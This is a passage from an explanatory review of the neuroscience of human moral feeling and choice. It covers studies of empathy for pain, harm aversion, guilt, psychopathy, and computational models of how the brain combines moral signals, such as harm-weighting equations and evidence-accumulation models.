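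Some earlier studies of people found local patterns of brain activity common to felt and observed pain. Krishnan and colleagues object that these patterns were not specific to pain, because they also responded to disgust and unfair treatment. That counts against the idea that we feel another's pain as pain. It matters less for compassion, since a shared sense that something bad is happening could move a person to help, whether or not the brain represents it as pain.

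People also differ in how they respond to others' pain, and as many as a quarter report feeling pain themselves when they see someone hurt. Li, Racey and colleagues (2025), in *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary*, recruited 40 such people and 25 who do not feel others' pain. Participants received electric shocks in the scanner and, on other trials, believed that the experimenter was receiving them. Ordinary comparisons of regional activity did not distinguish the groups. But a classifier trained to tell from finer patterns whether the participant or the experimenter was being shocked made more mistakes with the people who feel others' pain, in the same regions that respond to physical pain. A shared code for one's own and others' pain may therefore be more pronounced in some people and disappear when researchers average over everyone. Still, a classifier's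 failure to separate the two kinds of pain is less direct evidence of a shared code than a model that learns one and predicts the other.

### Dulling one's own pain

Placebo experiments avoid some of these difficulties because they change people's pain instead of only recording brain activity. If empathy for pain uses the same brain processes as one's own pain, dulling those processes should also reduce empathy. In 2015 Markus Rütgen and colleagues gave volunteers an inert pill and told them it was a powerful painkiller. In a scanning study of 102 people, those who felt less pain after the pill also reported less empathy for another person's pain, and their brain responses to that person's pain fell in the anterior insula and the middle of the cingulate cortex. In a further study of 50 people, the team added naltrexone, which blocks the receptors for the brain's own opioids. The drug removed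 the placebo's effect on the volunteers' own pain, and their empathy returned to normal.

Li and colleagues count the opioid result as evidence for a shared representation, and it is probably the best evidence there is in people. But it does not identify a circuit, since opioid receptors are spread widely through the brain. The effect may also extend beyond pain. The same group later found that the placebo dulled reactions to unpleasant touch, both felt and observed, although naltrexone did not restore them. So a placebo seems to make unpleasant things in general less unpleasant, and to have a further effect on pain that depends on opioids.

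### Recordings from human nerve cells

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes deep in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures begin, and a few patients agree to take part in experiments while the electrodes are in. There is less evidence than reviews often suggest for neurons in the human ACC that respond both to a painful stimulus and to the sight of someone else receiving it. *Intracranial human recordings reveal association between neural activity and perceived intensity* (Soyman, Bruls and colleagues, 2022) describes the original report as documenting a single neuron that fired more at the sight of a finger being pricked.

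Soyman and colleagues recorded from the insula instead. Seven patients watched two-second films of a woman in pain and rated how much it hurt. Some films showed her face as she received a shock, and others showed a belt striking her hand. At 27 of 85 recording sites, electrical activity rose with the patient's rating, far more than the four or so expected by chance. The activity increased only once the pain looked at least moderate. It followed the belt's movement as the belt hit the hand but not as it was lifted, so these sites were not simply detecting motion.

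Three of the patients also had wires fine enough to record single cells. Of 28 probable neurons, eight fired more the worse the pain looked. Two of these did so for both kinds of film, three only for hands and three only for faces. These different preferences occurred side by side in one patient, so a single general alarm signal is unlikely to explain the responses.

These cells are the nearest human counterpart to the ones in the rat ACC. The recordings show that cells in the insula themselves respond to another's pain, which scanning cannot establish because changes in blood oxygen can reflect signals arriving from elsewhere. But the patients felt no pain themselves in the experiment, so nobody knows whether the same cells would have fired for it. The films showed no other emotions, and Soyman and colleagues do not claim that the cells respond only to pain. The experiment also did not test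 whether the patients would care less if the cells were switched off.

### How a victim's pain enters blame

Feeling another's pain becomes a moral matter when it affects how we treat or judge people. If two drunk drivers fall asleep at the wheel and one hits a tree while the other hits a person, most people blame the second driver much more, even though both made the same mistake. Philosophers call this moral luck. Patil, Calò and colleagues (2017), in *The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame*, propose that we blame the unlucky driver partly because we empathise with the victim.

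In four preliminary studies, people who scored higher on some measure of empathy, or who thought the victim had suffered more, judged accidental harm more severely. The correlation was weak, between 0.13 and 0.18 in three of the four studies, which means that differences in empathy accounted for about 2 or 3 per cent of the differences in judgment. In a further experiment, researchers told some participants to share the victim's pain. These participants wanted more punishment for the accident but did not think the act any more wrong, though the evidence that the instruction affected the two judgments differently fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.06).

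Patil and colleagues then scanned people as they read 36 stories, and obtained usable scans from 42 of them. In one story, someone puts a white powder into another person's coffee. The powder may be sugar or poison, and the person adding it may believe it is either. Participants rated how acceptable the behaviour was and how much blame that person deserved. To locate the regions of interest in each participant, the researchers also showed them films of people hearing painful sounds. The regions that responded included the ACC and the insula.

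The more active these regions were while someone made a judgment, the harsher the judgment, and this link was stronger when the victim had been harmed. This result supports the theory best, and others fit it less well. The regions became more active when participants learned how the story ended, but equally so whether the victim died or was fine. Patil and colleagues suggest that participants were imagining possible harm even when none occurred. Participants may also have been paying most attention to the ending, since these regions respond to many things that hold attention. When participants judged accidents, the regions were more active for blame than for acceptability, as the theory predicts, but the ratings in the scanner did not show the corresponding difference that this activity should explain. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that their "empathy network" is not specific to empathy,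 so the reverse inference from its activity to empathy depends on how well the stories and the localising films isolate empathy.

Another study measured brain activity and moral judgment at separate times. Christov-Moore, Conway and Iacoboni (2017), in *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others*, scanned 19 adults while they watched a needle pierce a hand or a cotton bud touch it. At least a month later, the participants answered ten moral dilemmas, each in two versions. In one version, causing harm prevents something worse. For example, smothering a crying baby stops soldiers from finding and killing a group of villagers. In the other version, the same act achieves much less, such as sparing the villagers forced labour.

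A person may reject harm because it is harm, or because its benefits do not outweigh it. We can estimate these two tendencies separately by using both versions of the dilemmas. Let *p*₁ be the share of dilemmas in which someone rejects the harm when its benefits do not outweigh it, and *p*₂ the share when they do. The tendency to judge by outcomes is then *U* = *p*₁ − *p*₂, and the tendency to reject harm as such is *D* = *p*₂ / (1 − *U*). Someone who rejects the harm in nine of ten dilemmas of the first kind and six of ten of the second has *U* = 0.3 and *D* = 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86.

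Activity in the posterior inferior frontal cortex, a region involved in representing actions and bodily sensations, predicted *D* but not *U*. Because watching a needle involves no wrongdoing, Christov-Moore and colleagues conclude that people who reject harm are responding to the victim, and not only to the thought of doing something terrible themselves. This is plausible but uncertain, since a squeamish person might dislike both the needle and the thought of smothering a baby, regardless of how much they care about others. The study also had only 19 participants, so the correlation between brain activity and answers needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

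### Serotonin and oxytocin

Drugs let experimenters change brain chemistry and see whether moral behaviour changes too. Molly Crockett and colleagues devised a task in which people choose between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer. The chooser always gets the money, but the shocks go to the chooser on some trials and to a stranger on others. The task measures harm aversion by how much money people give up to prevent a shock. Most people give up more to spare the stranger than to spare themselves.

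In 2015 Crockett's team gave healthy volunteers either a placebo or a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that slows the removal of serotonin from synapses. Citalopram increased harm aversion without changing how painful the shocks felt. Other volunteers took levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine. It reduced the extra weight they gave to the stranger's pain over their own.

This is causal evidence about something close to a moral feeling, and the size of the effect was measured. But citalopram made people more reluctant to shock themselves as well as others, so serotonin seems to affect how bad harm looks in general rather than concern for others in particular. Levodopa did change the difference between people's reluctance to shock themselves and their reluctance to shock others, although its effect was weaker. Both chemicals reach much of the brain, and neither result shows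 which cells produced the change. These interventions are less precise than the ones in mice, where experimenters could interrupt the vasopressin signal at successive points along its pathway.

The record for oxytocin is worse. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported that men who inhaled it through the nose trusted a stranger with more money in an economic game. The finding made oxytocin famous as a chemical of trust, and a great many papers cited it. *The Neural Basis of Human Social Values* (Zahn, Moll and colleagues, 2008) did so when linking moral feelings to the brain systems for attachment. Attempts to repeat the experiment gave mixed results. In 2020 Carolyn Declerck and colleagues, including one of the original researchers, published a replication with 677 participants, with the methods and analysis fixed in advance. Oxytocin had no overall effect on trust. It is also unclear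 how much of a nasal dose reaches the relevant parts of the brain. Oxytocin may still matter to human attachment, but the 2005 experiment does not support that claim.

### Harm aversion in dementia

Behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia wears away the front of the brain and often changes a person's behaviour before it affects memory. Patients may start stealing, lying or making sexual advances to strangers. In *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy*, Phan, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave Crockett's task to 23 of these patients and to 20 people with Alzheimer's disease, who rarely behave this way.

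The frontotemporal patients were less averse than the Alzheimer's patients to harming both others and themselves. Among all 43 patients, those less averse to harming others tended to have thinner cortex in the right vmPFC and the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes (*p* < 0.03). The relationship was not significant on the left (*p* = 0.07), but the two slopes were almost the same (0.21 and 0.19), so the study gives little reason to think that the right side matters more. Aversion to harming oneself was not significantly related to thickness on either side.

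Phan and colleagues also asked relatives about the patients' behaviour. Patients with less aversion to harming others broke more rules and seemed more callous and self-centred, but were no more aggressive. Harm aversion was unrelated to scores on a test of attention and planning, which suggests that the less averse patients had not just failed to follow the task.

A significant result for harm to others and a non-significant one for harm to oneself do not establish that the two differ, so we can't conclude from them that this region holds our concern for other people. Phan and colleagues found no significant difference when they tested whether harm to self and harm to others related differently to patients' everyday behaviour. The patients also knew that nobody would receive any shocks, so their choices were hypothetical. Earlier research found broadly the same results with imaginary shocks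 as with real ones, though not in people with dementia. In an earlier scanning study of healthy people, however, activity in this region tracked the value of the options when the shocks were for oneself but not when they were for others. Phan and colleagues suggest that the region adjusts the value of an option according to who gets hurt. If so, it is more involved in integrating a feeling into a choice than in producing the feeling.

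### Psychopathy and the amygdala

Psychopathy looks like a natural experiment on moral feeling, because people with the condition understand what others want and can be charming, but show little guilt or concern for those they hurt. In the 1990s the psychologist James Blair proposed an explanation that later centred on the amygdala. Most children find another person's fear or distress unpleasant, and so learn to avoid the acts that cause it. A child whose amygdala responds weakly to distress would not learn this way, and would grow up knowing the rules but feeling little guilt about breaking them.

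If this were right, it would give a mechanism for conscience, in which a part of the brain shapes adult conduct through learning. Some imaging studies found a smaller or less responsive amygdala in people with psychopathy, but many others did not. The theory had guided much of the field for two decades when Philip Deming, Mickela Heilicher and Michael Koenigs reviewed the research in 2022 and judged the amygdala findings unreliable. Small studies can miss real differences, so the hypothesis may still hold in some form, perhaps for particular tasks or kinds of patient, but it is not established.

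An experiment published in 2013 by Harma Meffert and colleagues also casts doubt on the idea of a missing part. Offenders with psychopathy and other men watched films of hands hurting or caressing each other. The offenders' brains responded less when they just watched, but the difference shrank considerably when the researchers asked everyone to try to feel what the people in the films felt. This suggests that the offenders could respond to other people's feelings but did not usually do so. The problem might then lie in attention or motivation, which a theory about one weak brain structure does not explain.

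### What carries over from the animals

Part of the animal account of compassion also applies to people. In people, the ACC and insula respond to others' pain, and Soyman and colleagues report that damage to these regions and to the somatosensory cortex impairs how both humans and other animals perceive and share others' emotions. A few recorded cells track how much another person is suffering. Placebos and drugs can increase or decrease empathy or harm aversion. Human compassion therefore probably grew out of something like the responses seen in rats.

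The human evidence does not show that the circuits are the same as in mice. The pathway that makes mice groom a hurt cagemate runs through particular vasopressin-sensitive cells in one small part of the amygdala, and a scanner cannot pick out those cells in a person. Krishnan and colleagues found that the amygdala is active when people look at injuries, which is compatible with such a pathway but also with many others. Nobody has shown that silencing a defined set of human cells abolishes compassion, or that activating them produces it. By the standard set earlier for a mechanism, researchers have identified some of the parts involved in human compassion but little of how they are organised.

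Guilt and indignation are less well understood, because there is no animal circuit to start from. Zahn and colleagues scanned people as they read sentences in which they acted generously or stingily towards their best friend, or the friend did so towards them. Afterwards the participants chose the word that best described how each sentence had made them feel. Those who reported guilt more often showed more activity in the subgenual cingulate, the lowest part of the ACC (the correlation was 0.66), but across the whole group no region responded more to guilt than to pride and indignation. Indignation was associated with activity in the insula and the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex. The insula was also active in pain and disgust, so no one could tell from that activity alone that a person was indignant.

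At a mechanical level, researchers currently know little more about guilt and indignation in people than which brain regions tend to be active. For guilt, there is also some evidence beyond correlation. Patients with vmPFC injuries show less of it, which suggests that losing this region weakens the feeling, but such injuries disturb many other things too. Neither finding would let a researcher predict when a particular person will feel guilty, or how strongly.

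## How does the brain combine these signals into a moral choice?

Suppose a woman in a laboratory can earn money by letting a stranger receive electric shocks. She may wince at the thought of his pain, want the money, remember a rule against hurting people, and wonder whether he agreed to the shocks, but she can only accept or refuse.

There are four main accounts of how the brain combines these signals into a single choice. The psychologist Joshua Greene describes a conflict between automatic feeling and deliberate reasoning. Fiery Cushman, also a psychologist, thinks the conflict is between the value people attach to actions and the value they attach to outcomes. The common-currency hypothesis is that the brain scores moral and selfish considerations on a single scale and picks the option with the better total. The social-brain hypothesis is that moral choices depend on neural processes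 that evolved for life in groups.

These accounts overlap, and Greene himself has gathered some of the best evidence for a common scale. But they lead to different predictions about how long a moral choice should take, how brain damage should change it, and whether it should look like other choices on a brain scan.

### Feeling against reasoning

Greene's dual-process theory grew out of two puzzles about a runaway trolley. In the footbridge dilemma, the trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a bridge into its path. Most people think pushing him would be wrong. Yet most approve of hitting a switch that sends the trolley down a side track, where it kills one person instead of five. Greene argues that the thought of pushing a man to his death sets off a strong aversion, which usually overrides the reasoning that one death is better than five. The thought of hitting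 a switch does not set off such a strong aversion. Philosophers call an answer utilitarian if it favours the best overall result, and deontological if it respects a duty or prohibition.

*Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment* describes a proposed sequence. The vmPFC produces the feeling, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC), on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe, does the reasoning. If they favour different answers, the ACC detects the conflict and signals a need for control. The choice then follows the reasoning entirely if the front part of the DLPFC manages to impose the reasoned answer, and the feeling entirely if it doesn't.

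The theory predicts that a distracting second task will slow utilitarian answers but not deontological ones, and *Cold or calculating?* (Wiech, Kahane and colleagues, 2013) cites an experiment that found this. The theory also predicts that people with weaker feelings will give more utilitarian answers. Several teams have found that patients with vmPFC damage make more utilitarian judgments than healthy people.

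However, a utilitarian answer need not come from reasoning. Wiech and colleagues scanned 16 volunteers, who also filled in personality questionnaires. Those who more often agreed to harm one person to save several scored higher on "need for cognition", a liking for effortful thought (correlation 0.51), and on "psychoticism", a trait that includes low empathy (0.58). The two traits were almost unrelated. Only psychoticism correlated with lower activity in the subgenual cingulate, which the previous section linked to guilt. So one person may say "push" after reasoning past a strong aversion, and another because he feels little aversion. Sixteen people are too few to estimate these correlations precisely.

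Critics also dispute the anatomical part of the theory. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) notes that Greene came to distinguish a part of the prefrontal cortex that reasons about consequences from one that exercises control, but that he cited as evidence two sources that remain unpublished. It also revisits a study of six patients with vmPFC damage, and interprets the damage as including the front part of the DLPFC. If that part allows the utilitarian answer to prevail, damage to it should have made the patients less utilitarian, but they became more so.

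### Values attached to actions

Some American travellers feel compelled to tip a waiter 20 per cent even in a country where nobody tips. They have learned that good service requires a tip, and the feeling persists where the reason for it is absent. Cushman (2015), in *From moral concern to moral constraint*, doubts that they are worried about the waiter's finances.

Cushman borrows a distinction from the study of learning. A model-based system represents how the world works, asks what each action would lead to, and values the action by its expected results. A model-free system stores a value for the action itself, based on what followed it in the past. The usual equation for this kind of learning is

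new value = old value + *α* × (outcome − old value)

where *α* is the learning rate and the bracket is the prediction error, the gap between what happened and what the learner expected. Suppose a child starts with a value of 0 for hitting, each blow brings tears and a scolding worth −10, and *α* is 0.2. After one episode the value of hitting is −2, after two it is −3.6, and after three it is −4.88. If the child later meets a case in which hitting would do some good, the stored value is still negative, because nothing in the equation refers to what the blow would achieve this time.

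This theory gives another explanation of the footbridge dilemma. Direct physical harm has usually led to bad results in the past, so people find it hard to endorse even when an assessment of outcomes favours it. Both kinds of value are learned, so the conflict need not be between emotion and reason. A distinctive test of the theory is to break the link between an action and its usual result and see whether people still value the action as before.

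In *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and Crockett (2020) tested for the two kinds of learning as participants tried to avoid painful shocks, some for themselves and some for a stranger. Participants relied more on model-free learning when the shocks were for the stranger. The researchers suggest that brains may be prepared to turn harm avoidance into a habit, much as people readily learn to fear snakes. This supports Cushman's idea in an experiment with real consequences. But the participants were learning new associations in a laboratory, so the study does not show that a lifelong aversion to pushing people off bridges comes from the same process.

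Cushman himself points out some difficulties. Research on habit has focused on the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, but damage there shows little association with abnormal moral behaviour. Habits also don't usually feel important. For example, people tie their shoes automatically without feeling that it would be terrible to stop.

### An exchange rate between money and pain

Researchers who favour a common currency start from ordinary choices, such as what to eat. *Neuroscience of Moral Decision Making* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes the process in stages. The brain first represents what is good and bad about each option, partly in the reward system and the insula. The vmPFC and perhaps the ACC then combine these into a value for each option and compare the values. Finally, the DLPFC and part of the parietal lobe turn the result into an action. If moral choices work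 the same way, a person's concern for a stranger should be exchangeable for money at some rate.

Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014), in *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, measured that rate with the money-and-shocks task described in the previous section. The core of their model is one equation:

*V* = (1 − *k*) × *m* − *k* × *s*

Here *V* is the net value of the more harmful option, *m* is the extra money it brings and *s* is the number of extra shocks. The weight on harm, *k*, runs from 0 to 1. Someone with *k* = 0 will accept any number of shocks for a profit. As *k* approaches 1, a person will pay more and more to avoid a single shock.

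For example, a person might be offered 8 units of money for 5 shocks. With *k* = 0.5, the net value is 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 5 = +1.5, and the person should accept. With *k* = 0.7, it is 0.3 × 8 − 0.7 × 5 = −1.1, and the person should refuse. The choice changes at *k* = 8/13, or about 0.62, where the net value is zero. More generally, a person is indifferent when the money per shock equals *k*/(1 − *k*). This amount is 1 unit at *k* = 0.5 and about 2.3 units at *k* = 0.7.

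People have one value of *k* for their own pain and another for a stranger's. *Most people would rather harm themselves than others for profit* (PsyPost, 2014), a University College London account, reports that in a study of 80 pairs of adults, people gave up on average twice as much to spare the stranger as to spare themselves. If someone would pay 1 unit to spare herself a shock and 2 to spare a stranger, her *k* is 0.5 for herself and about 0.67 for the stranger.

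Later work suggests that people are less generous than this implies. Lukas Volz and colleagues found the same extra reluctance to profit from a stranger's pain. But they also found that, in the words of their 2017 paper's title, *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, and they described the participants' behaviour as "egoistically biased altruism". A single exchange rate between "self" and "other" would miss this, because people's choices depend on whether the stranger stands to be hurt or merely to gain.

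Even in the shock task, *k* is not the only number that matters. Crockett's 2015 drug study, *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, used a fuller model with a second number, *λ*, for loss aversion, the tendency to mind getting worse off more than one welcomes getting better off. It multiplies any money lost and any shocks added. Compare two people who face the offer above:

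| | Gain 8 units, add 5 shocks | Pay 8 units, remove 5 shocks |
|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.7, *λ* = 1 | −1.1: refuses | +1.1: pays |
| *k* = 0.5, *λ* = 2 | −1.0: refuses | −5.5: does not pay |

Both people refuse to profit from the shocks, but only the first cares enough about harm to pay to remove it, while the second mostly dislikes making things worse. The study therefore included both kinds of trial. With both numbers estimated from each person's behaviour, the model correctly predicted 84 per cent of choices in one group and 85 per cent in another.

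Other moral feelings fit the same form. *Neurocomputational mechanisms engaged in moral choices and moral learning* (Qu, Bénistant and Dreher, 2022) collects equations for inequality, dishonesty and guilt. The guilt equation subtracts a penalty when someone returns less money than the person who trusted them expected. Suppose a man holds 20 units and the investor expects 10 back. If he returns only 4, he keeps 16, but the equation subtracts the shortfall of 6 multiplied by his guilt weight. With a weight of 0.5 he ends up with 13, which is better than the 10 he would have after returning the full amount. With a weight of 1.2 he ends up with 8.8, so he is better off returning what the investor expects. The equation can predict choices even though, as the previous section showed, nobody has found a circuit for guilt.

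### Worse pain or worthless money?

The weight *k* does not distinguish between two reasons for refusing to shock a stranger. The stranger's pain may seem especially bad, or money earned that way may seem worth less. Either one raises the price per shock in the equation, so researchers cannot tell them apart from choices alone.

Crockett and colleagues tried to separate them in a 2017 fMRI experiment, described in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* (Yu, Siegel and Crockett, 2018). If other people's pain counts for more, the people most reluctant to shock a stranger should show the strongest response to the stranger's shocks in brain regions that respond to pain. The ACC and insula did respond when participants considered the shocks, but the strength of this response did not predict who would give extra weight to the stranger's pain. The dorsal striatum, part of the reward system, responded less to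 money earned by shocking the stranger than to money earned by shocking oneself, and this difference was largest in the people who gave the stranger's pain the most extra weight.

So moral considerations may affect the choice by making the profit less valuable to people. They might discount such money because they expect to feel guilty or fear blame, as Yu and colleagues suggest. The experiment also weakens the assumption, encouraged by research on empathy, that people whose brains respond most to another's pain will sacrifice most to prevent it. But it does not rule out a role for empathy. A brief response to another's pain might lower the value of the money even if the two don't vary together across people, since a correlation between individuals is weak evidence about what happens within one person.

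### Prices and prohibitions

Most people treat "do not kill" as a rule, not as one consideration to weigh against others. An equation that weighs money against harm has trouble representing such a rule. Someone with *k* = 0.7 will accept five shocks for anything above about 11.7 units of money. At *k* = 0.99 the price rises to 495 units, but the person will still accept. Only at *k* = 1 will she refuse every sum, but money then counts for nothing, so she would also hand over everything she owns to prevent one shock. Many people who would never hurt a stranger for profit would not make that sacrifice.

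Cushman raises the same objection to his own theory. Model-free values exist to trade off against one another, so they can explain why murder always feels highly undesirable but not why it would feel strictly forbidden. He considers three possible explanations. The values may be so strong that they feel absolute. The feeling may also come from the content of the rule, since "murder is wrong" has the form of a law and mentions no exceptions. Or it may come from something else, such as the habit of judging other people by standards that apply to everyone.

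An experimenter could test whether people who refuse are still weighing considerations by offering more money and checking whether refusals gradually decrease. In practice, nobody can offer enough money to test this with serious harms. The shock task avoids this problem by using small payments and mild harms, which most people treat as negotiable. Its results therefore show that people weigh considerations in some moral choices, but not whether they do so when they believe a rule is binding.

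### From net value to a choice and a response time

The equation gives a number, but it doesn't explain why people are not perfectly consistent or why they take time to decide. Evidence-accumulation models, or sequential sampling models, explain both. The decider repeatedly takes a noisy sample of the difference between the options and adds it to a running total. She accepts when the total reaches an upper threshold and refuses when it reaches a lower one. Her response time is the time this takes plus a constant for reading the offer and pressing a button.

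Let the thresholds be at +*a* and −*a*, and let *v*, the drift rate, be the average movement of the total per second. If the total starts at zero and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 over one second, then

probability of accepting = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*av*))

average decision time = (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*av*)

where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Suppose the drift is half the net value. The two people from the worked example, and a third for whom the options are almost equal, would then behave as follows:

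| Net value | Accepts, *a* = 1 | Time, *a* = 1 | Accepts, *a* = 2 | Time, *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | 82% | 0.85 s | 95% | 2.4 s |
| −1.1 | 25% | 0.91 s | 10% | 2.9 s |
| +0.1 | 52% | 1.0 s | 55% | 4.0 s |

People choose quickly and consistently when they strongly prefer one option, and more slowly and erratically when the options are nearly tied. A higher threshold makes people slower but more consistent. Crockett's team used a standard formula, the softmax, to turn net value into a probability. With these settings, the accumulation model gives the same probabilities and also predicts how long the choices take.

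This matters for the dispute about feeling and reasoning because researchers have often treated a slow answer as a sign that someone overrode an impulse. In an accumulation model, an answer can be slow just because the options are close in value. Crockett and colleagues found that people took longer to decide when the shocks were for someone else, and said that this was consistent with deliberation. The delay could also mean that people raised their thresholds, or that the options were more evenly matched. Researchers can distinguish these two explanations by looking at choices as well as response times, because a higher threshold would make choices more consistent and a closer match would make them less so. The effect of a distracting task on utilitarian answers is harder to explain this way, since distraction does not make the options any closer in value. But distraction might weaken the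 samples that represent the number of lives saved, which would explain the effect without a contest between two systems.

### Looking for the sum in the vmPFC

If the vmPFC combines feeling with an assessment of outcomes, it should be most active when a person has to use both. Shenhav and Greene (2014), in *Integrative Moral Judgment*, scanned people as they read 48 dilemmas in which saving the most lives required harming someone. After each dilemma, participants answered one of three questions: which option would produce better results, which they would feel worse about doing, or which was more morally acceptable. They did not know which question they would get until after reading the dilemma. The analysis included 35 people.

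Shenhav and Greene first tested whether moral judgments reflect both results and feelings. They used other participants' average ratings of each to predict how acceptable each person found the utilitarian option. Acceptability rose by 0.60 points for each extra point on results and fell by 0.30 for each extra point on feeling worse. This pattern fits a weighted sum, but it could also arise if people followed their feelings in some dilemmas and counted lives in others, because averaging over many judgments would give both results and feelings a weight.

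The imaging results were consistent with the brain adding these signals together. Amygdala activity was higher when the utilitarian option felt worse and, during the moral question, when people found that option less acceptable. The vmPFC was more active during the moral question than during either of the others. Activity in the two regions rose and fell together most closely when people reported feelings, less closely when they judged acceptability, and least closely when they assessed results.

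People were quickest to say which option had better results (4.1 seconds on average) and slowest to say which felt worse (5.1 seconds), with moral judgments in between. This fits poorly with the idea of a contest between fast feeling and slow reasoning, but people may have had the feeling some time before they reported it.

Hutcherson, Montaser-Kouhsari and colleagues (2015), in *Emotional and Utilitarian Appraisals of Moral Dilemmas Are Encoded in Separate Areas*, tested more directly whether the two kinds of appraisal compete. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 28 participants rated situations, such as torturing a terrorist or forcibly removing a child's organs, on how appealing or appalling they were, how beneficial or costly, and how appropriate overall. Separate brain regions represented the emotional and utilitarian appraisals independently, and both seemed to feed into an overall moral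 value in the vmPFC, much as in simple economic choices. The researchers found little evidence that activity in regions representing feelings suppressed activity in regions representing benefits, which would be expected if one system overrode the other.

These experiments make a weighted sum more plausible than a winner-take-all competition. However, people in both experiments rated feelings and results separately, which may have encouraged a division that brains don't usually make. Shenhav and Greene also acknowledge that, with only one answer per dilemma, they could not directly model how the vmPFC forms the combined value. Greater vmPFC activity during moral judgment could mean that the region adds up considerations, or that it does something else that moral judgment requires.

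*An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment* (Hu and Jiang, 2014) proposes one such alternative, that the vmPFC regulates emotion. This fits another of Shenhav and Greene's results, that more vmPFC activity went with greater acceptance of the utilitarian option after accounting for the amygdala. A region that calmed the aversion to harm would have that effect. But damage to the region should then leave patients with more aversion and lead them to give fewer utilitarian answers, whereas they give more of them.

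Patients with vmPFC damage are also hard to explain if the vmPFC adds considerations together, because losing it should then make judgments disordered, not biased in a particular direction. Shenhav and Greene suggest that the amygdala's signal influences choice mainly through the vmPFC, while explicit reasoning about results can also take another route. Damage to the vmPFC would then weaken the amygdala's influence more than that of reasoning. This is a reasonable guess, but it means that the vmPFC cannot be the only place where reasoning affects the choice.

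Patients with damage to both hippocampi, which are important for memory and for imagining scenes, show the opposite pattern. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that these patients approved of utilitarian options less often than healthy people did. The patients' skin also showed stronger signs of arousal. Moral decisions therefore depend on more than the region that supposedly combines the signals, and a theory of integration would have to explain how hippocampal damage gives feeling more influence.

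### Intention and the TPJ

Blame depends on what someone meant to do as well as on the harm they caused. People assign some blame to a person who tries to poison a colleague but uses sugar by mistake, and to a person who poisons a colleague by accident. If blame were intention multiplied by harm, it would be zero in both cases, because the first person caused no harm and the second intended none. Intention and harm must therefore each contribute to blame separately, whatever further effect they have together.

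The TPJ probably supplies the information about intention. Disrupting it changed how people judged failed attempts, and Cushman cites scans in which its activity patterns differed depending on whether someone had intended harm. The strength of its response also predicted how much intention influenced a person's judgments.

*Rapid rTPJ-driven cortical interactions encode malicious intentions during implicit moral evaluation* (2026) describes an attempt to track this signal as it leaves the region. Sixty-six adults watched films of intentional harm, accidental harm or neutral actions while doing an unrelated attention task. During the films, the researchers applied single magnetic pulses to the right TPJ, the left TPJ or a comparison sensory region, and recorded the brain's electrical response with EEG, which uses electrodes on the scalp to detect changes within milliseconds.

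A pulse to the right TPJ produced a response at the front of the head about 20 to 65 milliseconds later, and this response was larger when the harm was intentional than when it was accidental. The researchers traced the difference to the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region above the vmPFC that also helps people think about others' minds. Pulses to the other two sites produced no comparable effect. People with larger responses during intentional harm judged harm more harshly.

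The brain's response to the pulse shows how readily activity passes from one region to another at that moment, and it seems to pass more easily when someone is watching deliberate harm. The 20 to 65 milliseconds are counted from the pulse, so they measure how quickly the signal spreads, not how quickly the brain recognises a malicious intention. The link between the pathway and harsh judgments is a correlation, so the experiment does not show that the pathway causes them. It identifies a likely route for information about intention, but does not measure how much that information affects the judgment.

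The TPJ represents more than intention. Hu and colleagues describe a task in which people divided money with someone else. The reward system tracked their own profit, the right TPJ tracked the other person's gain, and the vmPFC tracked both but responded more to their own profit. In another experiment, magnetic stimulation of the right TPJ changed how people weighed profit against moral values in different contexts. The region could be described more broadly as supplying information about other people, including their intentions.

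### One model, two patterns of activity

In both the common-currency and social-brain hypotheses, the TPJ matters to moral choice. The hypotheses differ on what happens after the TPJ contributes, particularly on whether the brain then handles a moral choice like any other choice.

Several findings favour a common currency. Hu and colleagues report that vmPFC activity tracked how much people chose to give to charity, and that the reward system responded even to mandatory donations. But they also describe an experiment by Qu and colleagues that found two valuation networks. When participants decided whether to pay for a donation to charity, the relevant signal was in the caudate, part of the striatum. When they decided whether to accept money that would also benefit a bad cause, it was in the insula and the left DLPFC. The two decisions should have produced more similar brain activity if the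 brain weighed every moral value on one scale in one place.

*Moral and perceptual conflict processing* (Zhu, Ruff and colleagues, October 2026) compared moral choices with perceptual ones. Participants in a scanner alternated between the two kinds of choice about identical stimuli, so differences in what they saw could not explain differences in brain activity. The same evidence-accumulation model fitted both kinds well, which let the researchers calculate how strongly the two alternatives conflicted in each.

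Brain activity associated with this conflict differed between the two tasks. In some regions, including the TPJ, it rose with conflict in one task and fell in the other. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the brain uses similar computations for moral and perceptual decisions but implements them in fundamentally different ways. They take this as support for the social-brain hypothesis.

In Marr's terms, the two kinds of choice look alike at the level of procedure but different at that of physical mechanism. But accumulation models fit many kinds of quick choice between two options, so the fact that one fits both tasks is only modest evidence that the brain follows the same procedure in each.

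The comparison also does little to rule out a common currency. Its supporters mainly claim that the brain values a stranger's welfare in the way it values money or food. A perceptual choice has a correct answer and need not involve valuing anything, so the difference in activity might reflect the difference between judging value and judging fact, rather than anything specific to moral choices. A sharper test would add a third task, using the same stimuli, in which people chose between goods for themselves. If the pattern for these selfish choices matched the moral one, that would favour a common currency. If it resembled the perceptual pattern, or neither, the case for dedicated social processes would be much stronger.

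### Where the weights come from

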